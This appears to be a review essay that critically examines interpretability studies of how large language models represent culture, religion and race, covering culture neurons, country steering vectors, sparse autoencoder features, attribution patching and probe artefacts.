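Many studies treat each country as one culture. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) put sentences such as "I live in Turkey" before a question and count an answer as correct if it fits Turkey. This ignores differences between regions, classes and ethnic groups. They also treat each language as a proxy for a country, so they expect a question in Bengali to get an answer that fits Bangladesh, although many people in India speak Bengali too. They acknowledge that language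 is a noisy signal of culture.

Other studies use surveys of people's values, which can hide disagreement. If 60% of a country's people approve of something, a model that always approves matches the majority but misrepresents the other 40%. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that models whose answers fitted a culture better also gave less varied answers and overlooked minorities.

Local facts are easier to check. BLEnD, a set of everyday questions about different countries, includes a question about which family game is popular in China. But such facts reveal little about values, and they are often the same in neighbouring countries.

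A model can also portray a culture narrowly without stereotyping its members. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) calls any narrow portrayal "flattening" and uses "stereotyping" only for portrayals that consist of stereotyped descriptions. For example, a model that recommends Santorini for every Greek holiday flattens Greece without stereotyping Greeks. Interpretability research can flatten cultures too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that reducing a varied and changing culture to a simple vector may reinforce stereotypes.

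### Neurons that respond to one culture

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate neurons for a culture from neurons for its language. They combined 69 existing datasets into MUREL, a corpus of 85.2 million tokens that covers six cultures with one language each (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian). The corpus includes proverbs, survey statements, social norms, fairy tales, poetry, slang and dialect.

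For each neuron in the MLP blocks, they measured q, the share of a culture's tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. They then divided each q by the sum over all six cultures:

s(culture) = q(culture) / Σ q

A neuron that responds mainly to one culture has low entropy across these six values.

Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of the Persian tokens and 2% of the tokens from each other culture. Its values of s are 0.80 for Persian and 0.04 for each of the others, so its entropy is about 0.82. A neuron that is active on 10% of the tokens in every culture has the highest possible entropy, log 6, or about 1.79. Namazifard and Galke kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, or 4,588 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

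Namazifard and Galke used the same rule to find language neurons, using Wikipedia articles in the six languages. They then removed the neurons for each culture that were also specific to its language, such as Persian culture neurons that were also specific to the Persian language. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, and they call these "pure" culture neurons.

In the three multilingual models tested, culture neurons and language neurons were both concentrated in the upper layers. Llama 2 7B, whose training text was mostly English, also had a smaller group in the lowest layers.

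Ablating a culture's neurons raised the model's perplexity on text from that culture and had little effect on text from other cultures. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating only the pure culture neurons produced about 76.3% of the full effect. Ablating the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

Perplexity is an indirect measure of cultural knowledge. A model could predict Persian proverbs less well and still answer questions about Iran correctly. Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) test this knowledge more directly in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*. Suppressing the culture neurons they found lowered scores on cultural questions by up to 30% but left general language understanding largely intact.

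The two studies disagree about how specific these neurons are. Yamamoto and colleagues found that neurons for one culture also support knowledge of related cultures, and they identified other neurons that support knowledge of cultures in general. Namazifard and Galke found no neuron specific to all six of their cultures, but their method was very unlikely to find one because it kept only the neurons with the lowest entropy, and a neuron that responds equally to every culture has the highest possible entropy.

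### Whether the separation depends on the corpus

The culture neurons were identified on MUREL and the language neurons on Wikipedia, so the two sets could differ because the texts differ in genre. A neuron that responds to the old-fashioned German of fairy tales would rarely be active on Wikipedia. Subtracting the language neurons would therefore leave it among the pure culture neurons, although it responds to a style of German. The same applies to neurons that respond to slang or dialect, which MUREL includes on purpose and Wikipedia mostly lacks.

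The 1% cut-off adds to the problem because a neuron just inside the lowest 1% on MUREL and just outside it on Wikipedia also counts as pure, even if it behaves almost identically on both.

Researchers could measure how much genre matters by applying the language method to a second kind of text with little cultural content, such as user manuals translated into all six languages. If about half of the neurons selected using this text were missing from the Wikipedia set, the 56.7% figure would not be evidence of a separate representation of culture.

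A stronger test would pair each culture with several languages. Neurons for Iranian culture should respond to English texts about Iranian weddings and not to Persian texts about Danish weddings. MUREL has only one language per culture, so it cannot be used to tell whether a neuron responds to the culture or to the language. Namazifard and Galke have good evidence that different neurons matter for different kinds of text, but the separation of culture from language may not hold on a different corpus.

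### Answers with and without a stated country

Veselovsky and colleagues approached the same problem by varying the language and the stated country separately. They asked seven models nearly 12,000 questions about names, cities, food and customs in Turkey, Russia, France, Bangladesh and the United States. Each question offered two answers, usually a local one and an American one. They measured

gap = P(local answer, given "I live in Turkey" and the question in English) − P(local answer, given only the question in Turkish)

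The gap was usually above 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 points for Aya 8B, a multilingual model, in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. Gemma 2's gap was 35 points at 9 billion parameters and 22 at 27 billion. In one example, GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

The gap shrank dramatically when the researchers put a single word such as "baklava" or "Istanbul" before the translated question. The models could evidently understand the questions and had the local information, but the language of the prompt was too weak a cue to bring it out. This check was needed because the two prompts differ in language as well as context, so the gap could have come partly from models understanding Bengali or Turkish less well.

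Some failures to give the local answer were reasonable. When no country was stated, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about where the user lives and 32% of those about the user's name.

### A question about names in two languages

The researchers patched activations in Gemma 2 9B to find where the cultural context takes effect. In their example, an English prompt lists "George" as option 1 and "Sergey" as option 2 for a common name "here", and the model chooses George. The Russian version labels the options A and B instead. They copied the activation at the last token of the Russian prompt into the English run, one layer at a time.

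Changing the labels shows what the activation carries. The model should answer "2", the English prompt's label for Sergey, if the activation carries only the Russian context, and a letter if it carries the finished answer.

| Layer of the patch | Usual effect on the English prompt |
|---|---|
| Early | Little change; the model still answers "1" (George) |
| About 23 to 30 | The model answers "2" (Sergey) more often |
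| Late | The model answers with a letter from the Russian prompt |

A sentence stating where the user lives had a stronger effect than the language of the prompt, and in the same layers. This is better evidence than the neuron counts are that a model can represent cultural context separately from the language of its answer. But two cues can act in the same layers along different directions.

### A steering vector for each country

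Veselovsky and colleagues next computed a vector for each country, the difference between the mean last-token activations for questions that state where the user lives and for questions that don't. They added a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer while Gemma 2 9B generated its answer.

They also averaged the vectors of four countries and tested the result on the fifth, to find out whether one vector could work for several cultures. The table gives the share of answers that fitted the country.

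| Country | No context | Vector from the other four | Own vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.7% | 88.3% |
| France | 59.7% | 63.8% | 67.2% | 89.5% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 69.1% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 91.3% |
| United States | 59.9% | 66.4% | 74.3% | 89.5% |

Steering with a country's own vector closed between 25% (France) and 63% (Russia) of the gap between leaving the country unstated and stating it. The researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for each country, apparently using the same questions they tested on, so these gains are probably somewhat too high.

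A vector computed from English prompts also increased local answers in the other languages. Vectors computed only from questions about names raised the share of local answers from 42.6% to 66.7% on questions about cities, but only from 75.2% to 76.9% on CulturalBench, a set of more varied questions about customs.

The shared vector seems to help the model match its answer to the language of the prompt, though it may also work partly by steering the model away from American answers. For the United States, the vector's best result in the table came from subtracting it instead of adding it. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore repeated the test with five options, each from a different country. Adding the shared vector raised correct answers from 28.6% to 56.5% for Russia, from 21.9% to 37.1% for the United States, and only from 23.3% to 29.2% for France. A vector that only discouraged American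 answers could not have produced the increase for the United States.

### From local fact to caricature

The same kind of vector gives much less precise results when the model writes freely. The researchers published single examples in which they added each country's vector to an English request.

| Vector | Request for a local recipe | Request for a traditional dance |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Muhammara, which the model calls Syrian | Dabke, which it places in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine |
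| Russia | Borscht, which it calls Ukrainian | Khorovod, a Russian circle dance |
| Bangladesh | Chana masala, which it calls Bengali | Bharatanatyam, which it places in Tamil Nadu, India |
| France | Cassoulet from Toulouse | Cancan |

A vector that represents the Middle East in general is enough to make a model choose Istanbul over Chicago. When the model has to name a dish itself, the same vector can lead it to a Syrian dip. Accuracy on two-option questions can therefore be high even when the vector represents a culture only imprecisely.

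Even a precise association can become a stereotype, depending on the question. "Sergey" is a good answer to a question about common names in Russia. But the benchmark also includes the question "Which of the following names is most likely to be my name?", which requires the model to guess an individual's name from nationality. The guess may be statistically sensible, but a chatbot that called every Russian-speaking user Sergey would be stereotyping them. The activation could be the same in both cases, so examining it would not show whether the model was reporting a common name or stereotyping a person.

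Stating the user's country also made stories and other free writing more alike. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, rated steered texts as less stereotyped than texts from prompts that stated the country in every language except French, and as more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. Many of these differences are small compared with their margins of error, and no readers from the five countries checked the ratings.

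### Western dominance inside the model

Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, tested whether models internally confuse less prominent cultures with dominant ones. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about everyday life in 14 countries. When a model answered a question about Greek holidays with "Zakynthos", for example, they summed its activations for the nouns and verbs in the answer. They patched the sum into a second prompt, which made the model list related items, such as Crete, Rhodes and Istanbul. They kept the items most similar in meaning to the question.

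Their flattening score measures how many of one country's distinctive items also appear for another country. It compares how often an item k appears for a country with the number expected if items were spread evenly:

expected count = (all items for the country) × (all appearances of k) / (all items for all countries)

distinctiveness = (actual count − expected count)² / expected count

An item's distinctiveness is zero if it appears no more often than expected. The score from Greece to Turkey is the sum of the Greek distinctiveness of every item that is also distinctive of Turkey.

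Suppose the model lists 100 items each for Greece, Turkey and the United States, and "yoghurt" appears five times for Greece, four times for Turkey and never for the United States. The expected count is 3 for each country. Yoghurt adds (5 − 3)² / 3, or 1.33, to the score from Greece to Turkey, and (4 − 3)² / 3, or 0.33, to the score from Turkey to Greece. But people eat yoghurt in both countries, so the score cannot distinguish confusion between two cultures from a food they share.

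Yu and colleagues report that the models internalise a Western-dominance bias, and that wrong answers to multiple-choice questions tend to come from dominant or neighbouring cultures. Less documented cultures seemed less affected, probably because the models hold little information about them. But in the scores for Llama 3.1, relatively little of other countries' distinctive material flowed to the United States and Britain. The researchers think this suggests that the score corrects for how often those two countries appear, but it is weak support for a Western-dominance bias.

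A later version of the study, renamed *CulTrace*, uses a decoder (a model trained to describe another model's activations in words) to identify which culture each layer represents. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the decoder first named the correct culture at layer 12.8 on average for questions about China and layer 13.2 for the United States, but only at layer 21.9 for Algeria. Averaged over layers, it identified Spain 53.1% of the time and Algeria 6.9%. Before naming a country, it often named the wider region, such as North Africa.

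This model's most common wrong answer was Japan, whichever country the question was about. For a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, it was the United States. These results suggest that each model has its own default culture, which need not be Western. However, the default could instead come from the decoder, if it answers Japan whenever it cannot decode an activation. Giving the decoder activations from arithmetic problems would test this.

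### Sparse features for cultural knowledge

According to Yu and colleagues, *Deciphering cultural representations in large language models via sparse autoencoders* (Zou, Jiao and Hu, 2026) places cultural knowledge in the deeper layers because disturbing them harmed performance most, which fits Namazifard and Galke's results. But the model has less opportunity to compensate for a disturbance in later layers, so the size of the harm is only a rough guide to where the knowledge is.

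Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, found that features in early layers respond to words that name an identity, while features in later layers capture richer cultural meaning. When a prompt named no culture, the models tended to give typical examples from English-speaking countries. Changing the cultural features brought out rarer concepts and often made the text more faithful to the culture.

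Features don't always give this much control. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoder features could predict a type of response in its cultural experiments that it calls resistance. The best single feature had AUROCs of 0.62 in the Llama model and 0.66 in the Gemma model, where 0.5 is chance. All the active features together reached 0.72 and 0.79, and a probe on the full activation reached 0.78 and 0.83. The signal was therefore spread over many directions, and the sparse autoencoders lost part of it. The signal was concentrated in a few features only in the Qwen model, and even there the features predicted the response far better than they controlled it.

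Knowledge can also be present in a model's activations but missing from its answers. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested knowledge of mythology in 18 open models. It attributes between 51% and 76% of cases to the final conversion into word probabilities, and only 10% to 33% to flat representations. Jahanparast and colleagues described a similar loss at this step for survey opinions. By contrast, *CulTrace* locates confusion between cultures in the middle layers and recommends correcting it there. *CulTrace* and the mythology study used different questions, so both could be right. A model may confuse Algeria with its neighbours in its middle layers, yet represent a myth correctly and fail to name it.

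### Religion, violence and geography

Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, found an association between Muslims and violence in text generated by GPT-3. Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, later looked for a similar link inside five open-weight models, using sparse autoencoder features. They used short sentences about five religions, such as "This is a mosque", and others containing violent words, such as "terrorist" and "bomb". They recorded the 20 most active features for each sentence, then counted how many features each religion shared with the violent words.

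| Religion | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B chat | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | 42 | 45 | 22 | 28 | 12 |
| Christianity | 35 | 37 | 17 | 24 | 11 |
| Judaism | 35 | 37 | 17 | 27 | 11 |
| Buddhism | 36 | 37 | 17 | 24 | 11 |
| Hinduism | 38 | 36 | 17 | 24 | 10 |

Islam shared the most features with the violent words in every model, but in two of the five it led by only one feature. Most of the overlap probably has nothing to do with violence. In Gemma 2 2B, all the religious sentences together activated 51 features, and every religion shared at least 36 with the violent words. Many of these features may respond to sentences that begin "This is a". If so, Islam's eight extra features are a larger difference than the totals suggest. Sentences such as "This is a library" would provide the missing baseline.

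The counts for Gemma 2 9B also seem to contain an error. The paper reports that all the religious sentences together activated 18 different features, but that Islam alone shares 22 with the violent words.

Simbeck and Mahran also searched the texts that most strongly activate each religion's features for 12 words related to crime. Islam had the highest share in the three Gemma models, at 3.46% in the chat version against 2.44% for Christianity. Hinduism had the highest share in GPT-2 small (7.13%) and Llama 3.1 8B (4.44%). The link between Islam and violence therefore depends on the model and the measure. The researchers did not ablate or steer any features, so it is unclear whether the link affects what these models write.

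The geographical associations look more like knowledge. Asian places appeared most often with Hinduism and Buddhism, and Middle Eastern places with Islam. But Europe and North America were the most frequently mentioned regions overall, which Simbeck and Mahran attribute to media visibility. Part of the link between Islam and the Middle East comes from the method itself, because "Mecca" is both a word used to find features for Islam and a keyword counted as Middle Eastern.

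## Studies that apply several methods to the same model

Many studies of demographic attributes use only one method, so they may find a link inside a model without testing whether it affects the output. For example, Simbeck and Mahran found a link between features for Islam and violence but didn't test its effect on the output. Three studies from 2026 apply several methods to the same models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. They examine stereotypes in four languages, the opinions of American social groups, and race in clinical notes.

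### Attribution patching

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation tested. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes an approximation that needs only three passes in total. The researcher runs the model once on a "clean" text and once on a "corrupted" one. A backward pass on the corrupted run then computes the gradient, which is how fast the output would change with each number inside the model. For any activation, the estimated effect of copying it from the clean run into the corrupted one is

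estimated effect = gradient · (clean activation − corrupted activation)

Suppose the output is the margin by which a model prefers the correct answer. If the corrupted activation is (2, 1), the clean one is (5, 3) and the gradient is (0.4, −0.1), the estimated effect of the patch is 0.4 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.0. This assumes that the margin changes at a constant rate between the two activations. If it levels off halfway, a real patch might add only 0.5. Integrated gradients reduce this error but take more computing time.

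Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than real patching for testing every attention head at every token of a 100-token text in GPT-2 XL. Its estimates can be far off, so it is meant for finding candidates that researchers then check by other means. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects of connections between components. *AtP\** (2024), by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, also identifies two types of failure.

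Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's error in larger models. They averaged the error over the five attention heads with the largest real effects and expressed it as a share of the range of real effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, the error was 20% on a task about names and 53% on factual questions. In Gemma 2 9B, it was 61% on factual questions. Most of the error comes from nonlinear processing in the layers after the patched component. A correction that also estimates how the gradient changes reduced Llama's error from 20% to 8% on names, but only from 53% to 51% on factual questions.

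### Where stereotypes are readable and where they have influence

Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, compared probes with attribution patching in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using MBBQ, a version of the BBQ questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one example, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab on a phone, and the grandson struggles with the app. When asked who was not comfortable using the phone, Llama correctly chose the grandson in three languages but chose the grandfather in Dutch.

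The researchers added either the correct answer or the stereotyped one to the text and question. They averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a probe at each layer to tell the two versions apart. The best score was 0.85 in Llama, at layer 15 of 32, and about 0.90 in Qwen and Gemma, at layers 21 to 23. A perfect score is 1, and random labels gave about 0.5.

They then applied attribution patching to the residual stream. The estimated influence peaked at the last layer in all three models. The distance between the two peaks was 53% of the model's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen. Tumurchuluun and colleagues conclude that information about stereotypes is most readable well before the layer where it most strongly influences the output.

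The probes may have detected contradictions rather than stereotypes, however, because the stereotyped answer in every pair also contradicts the text. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising wrong answers on any subject. The probes scored higher than the random-label probes only from about layer 8, which suggests that the model had to combine the answer words with the context. Representing a contradiction would also require this, so the layer result does not show which of the two the probes detected.

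Texts in which the stereotyped answer is correct could show whether the probe learned to detect stereotypes or wrong answers. If the story said that the grandfather was struggling, a probe that detects stereotypes should still pick out "grandfather", while one that detects wrong answers should pick out "grandson".

The method itself also partly causes the late peak in influence. The model's next word depends only on the last token's activation after the last layer, so copying that activation from the clean run always reproduces the clean output, whatever the text is about. Nanda discusses a similar result in a task about names and calls it obvious.

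The linear estimate makes early and late layers even harder to compare, because it should be most accurate at the last layer, after which little nonlinear processing remains. Nanda calls the estimate a bad approximation for the residual stream in general, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing a rescaling step, one suspected cause of the inaccuracy, did not improve it.

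Influence is almost bound to peak at the end, so the size of the gap mainly reflects where the probe peaks. In Llama, 17 of the 32 layers (53%) come after layer 15. Influence was already detectable at layer 11 in Llama and layer 17 in the other two models, before the probes reached their best scores. The results therefore don't show that the models first represent a stereotype and only later use it. Patching what each layer adds, instead of the whole residual stream, would better show where the influence enters.

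The two methods also used different pairs of texts. One of the attribution tests compared questions with and without the sentence of evidence, so it traced the influence of a fact that counters the stereotype. The other compared questions whose correct answers match or contradict the stereotype. In that test, the late layers tended to push the model away from the stereotyped answer.

### Features across languages and categories

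Tumurchuluun and colleagues next used four existing sets of sparse autoencoders to find the features whose values differed most between a stereotyped answer and the alternative. One set, Llama-Scope, had published descriptions for 139 of the 1,741 features they selected. Of these descriptions, 123 matched the social category, such as age or disability, that they had selected the feature for.

This match is less informative than it looks because the researchers compared features at the answer itself, for example at "grandfather" and "grandson". A feature that responds to old age would distinguish these words even if the model had no stereotype about old people and phones.

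Ablation gives better evidence. The researchers removed one feature at a time and measured bias on SHADES, a separate collection of stereotypes, in English, Spanish and Dutch. Removing a feature sometimes lowered bias and sometimes raised it. For disability, removing Llama-Scope features raised the bias score by 0.280 on average, while removing Gemma-Scope features lowered it by 0.090.

To find features that act alike across languages, the researchers divided the spread of a feature's effects by their average size:

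specificity = (standard deviation of the changes in bias) / (average size of the changes)

A score below 0.5 means the effect counts as similar across the three languages. For example, changes of −0.08, −0.10 and −0.12 give a score of about 0.16. Applying the same formula to social categories instead of languages shows whether a feature has a similar effect on all of them.

| Sparse autoencoders | Features active at once | Features ablated | Average change in bias | Similar effect across languages | Similar effect across categories |
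|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 0.15% | 535 | −0.055 | 18% | 0 |
| Gemma-Scope | 1% | 744 | −0.016 | 6% | 0 |
| Llama-Multi | 33% | 499 | +0.0002 | 7% | 0 |
| Qwen-Multi | 82% | 702 | −0.0008 | 6% | 0 |

Llama-Multi and Qwen-Multi are hardly sparse. With thousands of features active at once, each probably carries little information, which may be why removing one had almost no effect. The ablation formula also replaces the model's activation with the sparse autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. Unless the baseline used the same reconstruction, some of the change in bias could come from the reconstruction error rather than the missing feature.

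The figures of 6% and 7% are no higher than chance would produce. If a feature's effects in three languages were independent random numbers around zero, the score would fall below 0.5 about 7% to 11% of the time, depending on how one calculates the standard deviation. Only Llama-Scope, at 18%, clearly exceeds this. With six categories instead of three languages, chance would produce a score below 0.5 less than 1% of the time. So part of the contrast between languages and categories comes from the number of values compared. Still, none of the 2,480 features affected all categories alike, so there is no sign of a general stereotype feature.

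### Distances between groups

Robbani tested whether Mistral-7B represents groups as similar when their opinions are similar, which a probe may not show even if it predicts each group's opinions fairly well. The test covered 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. It used answers to the American Trends Panel, a series of surveys by the Pew Research Center.

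Robbani used the Wasserstein distance to compare two groups' answers to a question. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution of answers into the other. For example, if two groups split (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) over three ordered options, 0.3 has to move two steps, from the first option to the third, so the distance is 0.6. Robbani averaged this distance over up to 300 questions for each pair of groups.

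To measure the internal distance, Robbani gave the model a short description of each group and saved the activation at the last token. The distance between two groups is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their activations. The last step is to check whether the two kinds of distance rank the pairs of groups in the same order. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Pair of groups | Survey distance | Rank | Internal distance | Rank |
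|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young Democrats, older Democrats | 0.10 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Older Democrats, older Republicans | 0.30 | 2 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Young Democrats, older Republicans | 0.35 | 3 | 0.04 | 2 |

The rank correlation here is 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Robbani computed this correlation at 1,089 places in the model, including all 1,024 attention heads. Picking the best of so many heads inflates the result, and even random data could produce a best correlation of 0.34 to 0.46. Robbani therefore chose heads using some of the groups or prompt wordings and tested them on the rest. The highest correlation was then 0.63. Heads matched the survey better than the residual stream did for five of the six combinations of attributes, with only a small difference for education and income.

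The wording of the descriptions is another possible explanation. Nearby income brackets have similar names, and people in them may also have similar opinions. Robbani used a separate text model to measure how similar the wording was, then controlled for this similarity in the correlation for head 16 of layer 11. The last column below gives the change in the model's answers when a prompt describes a different group, as a share of the model's total error in predicting the survey.

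| Attributes | Best head, held-out test | Head 16, allowing for wording | Change when the group is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.59 | 2.6% |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.35 | 1.0% |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.59 | 1.6% |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.58 | 3.6% |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.37 | 9.2% |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.23 | 1.2% |

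Race with religion has the weakest match, and the match depends heavily on how the description is worded. At the best head, the correlation was 0.45 with one wording and 0.16 with another. Survey noise can't explain the weak match, because two simulated samples of respondents gave almost identical distances. The same combination was the weakest in Qwen3 8B and in two models trained from it to simulate people. A good match for age or party therefore doesn't show that a model represents racial groups accurately.

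### Little effect on the answers

Swapping the group in the prompt barely changes Mistral's answers, as the patching experiments indicated. Robbani's main figure is less than 2% of the total error, but the average on the questions used for the table is 3.2%, or 3.9% for the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions.

Only one patching effect remained significant after correction, for race with ideology (p = 0.002). It was at layer 11, which Robbani had chosen in advance because of head 16. When Robbani patched each of the 32 layers in turn, no combination passed the stricter test that such a search requires.

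The surviving effect is for a combination that was one of the weaker matches to the survey. Robbani concludes that a model can represent groups faithfully without using that information. For religion with party, the test could hardly have found an effect, because swapping the group barely changed the answers. Education with income is a better example of Robbani's conclusion. On the questions used for patching, swapping the group had its largest effect for this combination, yet patching any single layer had no clear effect. The model could still be using information spread over several layers.

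The match between internal and survey distances also weakens when the prompt includes an opinion question. For education with income, the correlation at head 16 fell from 0.67 to 0.10, and for race with party it fell from 0.59 to 0.17. Only race with religion improved, from 0.33 to 0.49. Some of the structure that the model fails to use may therefore be absent when it answers. Robbani repeated the comparison with the weaker correlations and still found no relationship between how well a combination matches the survey and how much patching affects the answers, but a test with only six combinations could easily miss such a relationship.

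A simple baseline predicts a group's answer to a survey question by averaging the other groups' real answers, ignoring who is being asked. For groups defined by age and party, its average distance from the survey was 0.133, compared with 0.211 for a probe and 0.300 for the model's own answers. The comparison is fair because the probe had also trained on the other groups' answers to the same questions. The probe's improvement over the model therefore seems to come from learning how people in general answer a question. The probe ranked the groups no better than the model's own answers did.

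The patching results cover only Mistral-7B. Robbani repeated the comparison of distances in the Qwen models, but not the patching.

### Direct and indirect cues to race

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, studied race in chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, first with probes, then in neurons and then in the models' answers. Their main data are sentences from hospital notes. Some state the patient's race, while others mention only a language or country, for example by saying that the patient needs a Spanish interpreter.

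Separate probes trained on the final layer's residual stream reached 90% to 94% accuracy for sentences with direct cues and 76% to 82% for those with indirect cues. The difference is smaller than it seems because the groups are very unequal in size. On a score that weights each group equally, Mistral did slightly better with indirect cues (0.74) than with direct ones (0.70).

The probes' directions also corresponded to different words. The direction for Black patients was close to "African" and "black" with direct cues, but to "Haiti" and "Caribbean" with indirect cues. With indirect cues, the direction for White patients was associated with Russia, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the data. A probe for race can therefore depend heavily on which members of a group are in its training set.

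To find neurons, the researchers compared each probe direction with what every neuron in the last four layers adds to the residual stream. They took the 20 closest neurons and kept those whose output corresponded to words for the group. One neuron in Llama corresponded to Chinese surnames, and one in Qwen to "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation". Selecting neurons this way guarantees that they look related to race. The researchers searched only the last four layers, so the results cannot show that race is located there.

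They then asked the models to choose a patient's race from indirect cues alone. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen made the same mistake 27 times, while Mistral's most common error was to classify White patients as Black (16 times). Llama's error may have as much to do with geography as with prejudice, since part of Russia is in Asia.

To correct these errors, Hu and colleagues forced the neurons for the wrongly chosen group to be strongly negative:

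a′ = −k |a|

Here a is the neuron's original value and k is 5, 10 or 20. With k = 5, values of 0.3 and −0.3 both become −1.5. This goes further than ablation, because the neuron now lowers the likelihood of the words it would normally make more likely.

With k = 5, changing the neurons found with direct cues eliminated the original error in all three models. For previously misclassified patients, Qwen then gave the correct answer every time, Llama about 80% of the time and Mistral 75%. Changing the neurons found with indirect cues left some of the original error. Larger values of k caused new problems. At k = 20, Qwen gave unusable answers such as "Yellow" 63% of the time, and Mistral increasingly classified White patients as Asian instead of Black.

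These corrections are weak evidence that the neurons caused the errors. In Llama, the directly identified neurons for "Asian" already had a negative average value (−0.59) when the model mistook White patients for Asian. On average, they were counteracting the wrong answer, and the intervention strengthened that effect. The indirectly identified neurons had a positive average (0.33), but changing them helped less. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron's activity does not reliably predict its effect on the answer.

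The intervention may have only blocked the word "Asian" near the end of the model. That would leave "White" and "Black or African American", so even a guess would often be right. The reported corrections concern patients the models had misclassified. Testing the same change on Asian patients the models had classified correctly would show whether it improves classification or only prevents one answer.

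### Results by method

| Study | Reading the activations | Tracing the influence | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumurchuluun and colleagues | Probes separate correct answers from stereotyped ones best in the middle layers | Attribution patching gives the highest influence at the last layer | Ablating a feature can raise or lower bias, and no feature acts alike on all categories |
| Robbani | Distances between groups partly match survey answers, least well for race with religion | Swapping the group in the prompt barely changes the answers | Patching layer 11 has one effect that survives correction, for race with ideology |
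| Hu and colleagues | Probes find different directions for direct and indirect cues to race | Neurons that are more active during errors do not always have more effect on the answer | Sign-flipping removes the main error with direct-cue neurons but leaves part of it with indirect-cue neurons |

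## How a method can create the appearance of an encoding

Some disagreements between methods may come from the methods themselves. A method can make a model seem to represent an attribute in a certain place when the model represents something else there, or nothing relevant. Most research on these errors concerns facts, truthfulness or grammar rather than race and gender, but it tests the same methods.

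### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search to find directions in Gemma along which swapping activations changes the model's decision. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three neurons:

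neuron 1 = x, neuron 2 = 0, neuron 3 = x

output = 0 × (neuron 1) + 2 × (neuron 2) + 1 × (neuron 3)

Only neuron 3 carries the input to the output. Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but it is always zero. The table shows what happens when we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| What we patch | Neurons after the patch | Output |
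|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row lies halfway between neurons 1 and 2. The run with input 5 has a value of 3.54 along it, and the run with input 1 has a value of 0.71. Closing this gap adds 2 to each neuron. The extra 2 in neuron 2 raises the output by 4, so the patch seems as successful as patching neuron 3, although the network does not normally use neuron 2.

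The same thing could happen in a hiring model. One neuron's activation might differ between "Jamal" and "Greg" without affecting the decision, while another neuron affects the decision but has the same activation for both names. A search for a race subspace could find a direction that combines the two neurons, and intervening on that direction could change who gets an interview.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small. In a story where Mary and John go to a shop and "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary", partly by using information about which name came first. They searched the neurons of an MLP block and, separately, the residual stream for a direction that carries the order of the names. They then measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, expressed in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means that the model favors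 the wrong name on average.

The control removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the MLP block's output. This part can be large, because the block has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on the output.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Predictions that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
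| All neurons of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction after the control | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
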